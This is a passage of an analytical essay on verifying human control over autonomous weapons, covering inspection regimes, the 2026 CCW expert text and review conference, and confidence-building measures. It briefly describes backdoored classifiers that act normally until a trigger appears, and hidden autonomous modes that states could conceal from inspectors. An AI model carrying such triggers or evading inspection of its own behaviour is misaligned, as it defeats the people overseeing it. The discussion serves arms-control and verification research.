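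| | IAEA | OPCW | Human control of weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors examine | Nuclear material and the sites that handle it | Declared weapons and chemical plants | They would need software and records of attacks |
| How they gain access | Routine visits; short notice under the protocol; special inspections need the host's agreement | Routine visits; challenge inspections that the host can't refuse | No treaty gives a right of access |
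| What a breach leaves behind | Missing material, radioactive particles | Chemical residues, injuries | Sometimes nothing outside the state's own records |
| What can follow | A report to the Security Council | Loss of rights in the organisation, collective measures, referral to the UN | States have agreed on nothing |

Several features of these systems would suit military AI. A permanent staff can build expertise, and routine visits let inspectors enter a site without anyone accusing the host. Managed access could let a military show how an officer approved a strike without revealing the target. Both organisations leave penalties to governments, so inspectors can concentrate on the facts. The accounting methods would not work for software, because a state can copy it without using up any material.

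Syria's case shows that even good physical evidence may not lead to a strong penalty. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin in 2017. In 2021 the other parties suspended its OPCW voting rights. A government accused of hiding a software mode that bypasses human control could deny it much more easily.

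### Proposals for verifying human control

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann accepted that inspectors could not rule out a hidden autonomous mode by examining hardware. They proposed that a state should be able to prove that a person controlled each attack. The weapon system would make a tamper-evident record of what the operator saw and did. The state would keep the record and file its digital fingerprint with the treaty's organisation, which could ask for the record if somebody later questioned an attack.

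This would work against the 500 drones only if the organisation learned of the attacks from another source. A state would not file fingerprints for strikes in the hidden mode, so a sample of the filed records would look perfect. The organisation would have to start with wreckage, satellite images or survivors' reports and demand the matching record. If 2% of the known strikes used the hidden mode, a random check of 50 would have about a 64% chance of including at least one, and a check of 150 about 95%. The state could defeat this by telling a clerk to press "approve" whenever a drone had already chosen its target. If it saved the hidden mode for a future war, there would also be no attacks to check before then.

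Matthew Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, focuses on verifying the system itself. Inspectors would first establish what its AI does, examining only the parts relevant to the treaty so that the host could protect its other secrets. They would then need to confirm that nobody had changed those parts after the visit. One possibility is a physical unclonable function, a pattern of tiny manufacturing differences that identifies a chip and can reveal tampering. Another is to measure a processor's faint electromagnetic signals, which vary with the program it runs.

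Inspectors using these methods could catch a state that loaded the hidden mode after a drone was inspected, but only if they returned to check. They would not find a second fleet in an undeclared warehouse. They could also miss a mode that was already installed at the first inspection. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant a backdoor in a machine-learning classifier that no practical test of its answers will find. A drone with such a backdoor could behave normally until a particular pattern appeared in its camera feed.

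Engineers could make the inspectors' job easier by keeping the approval step separate from the AI. If the circuit that arms a drone's warhead needs a fresh code from the operator for each attack, inspectors can examine a small circuit and a short program instead of a large neural network. The state could still hide a device that supplied the codes automatically, but it would be a physical object that an inspector might find. However, the drone could not attack if the enemy jammed its radio.

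A single inspecting body could also make mistakes, leak secrets or favour one side. Multi-party verification would divide the work among states that distrust one another. Norway, Sweden, Britain and the United States practised joint inspection of a simulated nuclear weapon in 2017. For the drones, a rival state might choose 20 of the 500 and write the test scenarios, while a neutral laboratory ran the tests. Secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method, could in principle run the host's secret software on the rival's secret scenarios and reveal only how many attacks the software launched without approval. This would be slow for modern recognition software, and the parties would still have to confirm that the drones carried the same software.

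If 50 of the 500 drones had the hidden mode, the rival's random choice would include at least one about 88% of the time. The test would still miss the mode if no scenario contained the trigger, or if the host had left those 50 drones off its declaration. Adding more parties makes a biased result less likely but does not reveal undeclared drones.

A person may be more likely than a test to expose the hidden mode. People have to program it, test it and train crews to use it, and any of them could talk. In 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which Iran had not declared to the IAEA. A treaty could protect people who report violations to its organisation, but officers in a closed military would still take an enormous risk.

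Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control, because countries are still deciding how they want to use the technology. They recommend joint research by AI and arms-control specialists, and discuss confidence-building measures, which reduce suspicion through openness without limiting weapons. This programme is modest but realistic, because none of the technical schemes could catch a determined state that controlled both the software and the list of things to inspect.

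### The expert text of September 2026

Diplomats in Geneva have discussed the rules much more than how to verify compliance. On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the CCW's expert group adopted a report by consensus. It sets out elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons but creates no new legal obligations.

The text's working definition has an advantage over the American one, which depends partly on how a military intends to use a weapon. On the last day, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the group, said for the record that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers' purpose, according to a United Nations transcript. The 500 drones would count as autonomous weapons because of their hidden mode, even if no unit had ever switched it on. He added that, as under the American definition,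 choosing one particular formation counts as human selection but naming a class of targets does not.

An inspector could apply a capability test more easily than a test of intention, but the text does not provide for an inspector. When in den Bosch presented the report a few days later, he listed its main elements as the definition, the application of humanitarian law, human judgment and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. He did not mention a verification system, according to *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the United Nations' transcript of the preparatory meeting.

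The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS left every check to the state that owned the weapon. Each government would carry out its own legal reviews and test its own systems. It would also use "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents that might involve violations, but the draft stated no duty to report them to other parties. The draft encouraged states to share their review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

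Later changes mostly reduced what an outside body might one day check. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from 3 September, records the chair explaining that he had shortened one paragraph so it would not interfere "in internal matters". He also removed a paragraph against states making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that could not comply with humanitarian law. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he thought "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to address the risk of weapons passing to others.

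Inspectors are best at checking factories, stockpiles and shipments. A text that mainly governs how armed forces use weapons leaves them to check the secret records of individual attacks instead. The final version also lacks the traceability requirement that the Red Cross had called essential, which would have made those records more useful.

Türkiye joined the consensus but recorded its own interpretation of the report. It said that each state conducts legal reviews according to its own obligations, and that nothing in the report requires anyone to share source code or training data. It also denied that "control" requires a person to supervise a weapon directly at every stage. Other states don't have to accept this interpretation, but a government opposed to inspections could easily repeat it.

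### The review conference

The parties took this text to their review conference, which opened on 16 November 2026. Russia held up the opening day by demanding that observers, including campaigners and the Red Cross, speak only at the end of the session. No other state supported the demand, IBTimes UK reports.

At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate called human control important for compliance with humanitarian law but said that states should decide its "forms and methods". He saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians in war. If each state chooses its own method of control and judges its own compliance, a foreign inspector has no common standard to apply.

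The United States also opposed binding rules and proposed non-binding guidelines, which would have taken five years to write, until 2031. American diplomats have long preferred the term "human judgment" to "human control", arguing that the law of war does not require human control. Their position is consistent with Directive 3000.09.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press, citing Reuters. Seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, formally proposed starting negotiations. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that had said by August they were ready to negotiate from the experts' text, up from 42 a year earlier. Austria had warned in September that another round of discussion without a negotiating mandate would not settle the remaining disagreements.

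The International Committee of the Red Cross thought the July draft a strong enough basis for negotiations, but its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two additions. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other would restrict autonomous attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. To illustrate the danger of attacking other objects, the paper gives the example of a bus that carried soldiers for a while and then went back to carrying civilians. Neither provision mentions inspection, but both would help inspectors, because testing whether a drone's software treats a human shape or a bus as a target would be much easier than judging whether its operator had exercised enough control.

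The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block an agreement. On 21 November the conference agreed on a two-year mandate to "elaborate" an instrument. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relays the Swiss broadcaster RTS. The expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. As reported, the mandate does not require any state to report on its weapons, have them reviewed or admit an inspector.

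Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had supported negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. The result goes further than the 2021 review conference, which gave the experts only ten days in 2022 to consider proposals. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blamed that outcome mainly on Russia, the United States, India and Israel. But at the 2026 meeting the parties failed to review how they carry out the convention's existing rules, because they could not agree on procedure, Anews reports.

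The treaty's supporters could negotiate without the states that object, as others did for the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They could then require yearly reports and visits, but the treaty would not give anyone access to American or Russian weapons. It might still influence both countries if their allies refused to host or buy certain systems.

### Human control of nuclear launch

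Every technical method for verifying human control works least well for nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a person "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France made a similar commitment. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should maintain control over the decision to use them. Russia has not joined a comparable statement. It inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system built to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the country's leaders, although most accounts say duty officers had to take the final step.

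The 2022 promise covers more than the 2024 one because it includes the information the president relies on. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles. He was right: the satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. If software had combined the satellite data with other sources and presented its conclusion as near certain, an officer would have found it harder to disagree. A pledge about the launch decision alone, like the Senate's proposed nuclear clause, does not address this risk.

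Suppose a nuclear state breaks its human-control pledge by secretly installing a program that launches its missiles if headquarters falls silent for an hour. Other countries might have no evidence of this until a missile was launched. Gubrud and Altmann's records would not help, because there have been no attacks to compare them with. Mittelsteadt's inspectors would need to enter the command system, and what they learned could help an enemy disable it. A multi-party inspection would share that knowledge with even more countries.

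A declaration can be useful to states even if nobody can verify it. Within the declaring government, an engineer who proposes automatic launch has to argue against the leader's public promise. Diplomats from other states can ask specific follow-up questions, such as whether the declaring state uses AI to assess missile warnings. The answers may be false, but diplomats can also learn from a refusal to discuss the subject. A pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launch is also more believable than most, because few leaders want a program to start a nuclear war without their approval.

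The record of unverified promises is mixed. In 1991 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspections, and both countries made very large cuts. But the Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Bush and Gorbachev wanted to get rid of weapons that were costly and hard to guard, whereas the Soviet military thought germ weapons would give it an advantage. States are therefore more likely to keep an unverified promise when they have other good reasons to do what it requires.

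### The argument from unequal restraint

Opponents of strict rules argue that unverified restraint puts the honest side at a disadvantage. If one army waits for an officer to approve each attack and its enemy secretly does not, the enemy may shoot first. The White House made a similar argument in June 2026 when it said competitors used AI with little regard for human oversight. Supporters of restraint reply that human control also benefits the army that practises it by preventing attacks on its own troops, wasted weapons, civilian deaths and accidental escalation.

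Which side is right depends on whether an army would gain more from dropping the approval step in a particular task than it would lose through mistakes. Suppose an army that drops the step gains 5 in military advantage but loses 3 through mistakes, and loses another 4 if its enemy drops the step. Each army then gains 2 by dropping it, whatever the other does, but if both drop it, each ends up 2 worse off than if both had kept it. Good verification could prevent this, because each army could keep the step while checking that the other does too. If the losses from mistakes were 6 instead of 3, each army would do better to keep the step even if its enemy dropped it, so neither would need verification.

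The argument from unequal restraint is strong for defence against a salvo of missiles, where waiting for approval could lose the ship, and fairly strong for drones operating under heavy jamming. It is much weaker for a planned strike on a building, where the target will still be there the next day. If someone had spent ten more minutes checking the school in Minab and noticed the football pitch, the United States would have lost almost no military advantage. A government can therefore keep a strict rule for planned strikes even if its rivals do not, and make narrow exceptions for tasks in which seconds matter.

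Governments near a threatening neighbour may be less willing to accept limits that the neighbour rejects. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, mainly because they feared Russia, which had never joined. They knew that Russia used mines, so verification would not have changed their minds. But it could help when rivals wrongly doubt a state's restraint. If each side assumes that the other's weapons have a hidden autonomous mode, both may build one, and even incomplete evidence of restraint could slow them down.

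### Published reviews, peer visits and incident exchange

States could produce some of that evidence without a treaty or an inspectorate. The simplest step would be to publish yearly figures on legal reviews, including reviews of targeting software. Other governments could not verify the figures, but they could compare them over time and ask why a country with dozens of new drones had reported only two reviews. A voluntary system would probably have gaps. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention promised in the 1980s to exchange information every year, but in most years since, fewer than half have done so.

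Peer visits would let foreign officers see how a process works in practice. In 2013 France invited experts from other countries to examine how it carried out the Biological Weapons Convention. A military could do the same with an exercise in which its officers review AI recommendations about an invented city, so the visitors would see no real targets. The visitors could plant some faulty recommendations and count how many the officers caught. Because the host would have a reason to prepare its staff well, a bad result would be more informative than a good one. A unit that misses obvious faults in front of foreign visitors is unlikely to do better in routine operations.

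Even rivals could benefit from exchanging information about incidents. Under a 1972 agreement, American and Soviet naval officers met every year to discuss dangerous encounters at sea, and the meetings continued through some of the worst periods of the Cold War. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous military systems. If a patrol drone crossed a border because of a software fault, its owner could quickly explain the fault, and the other side might be less likely to treat the crossing as an attack.

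A military will be reluctant to reveal a fault that an enemy could exploit, such as a pattern of lights that makes a drone lose its way. It could delay its report until engineers had fixed the problem, or give the details to a neutral body that published only the type of failure. A state could also describe a deliberate provocation as a software fault, so any exchange of such reports should require supporting data, such as the drone's planned and actual routes. The CCW's expert group could add such an exchange to its draft before 2028 without first deciding whether the instrument will be binding.
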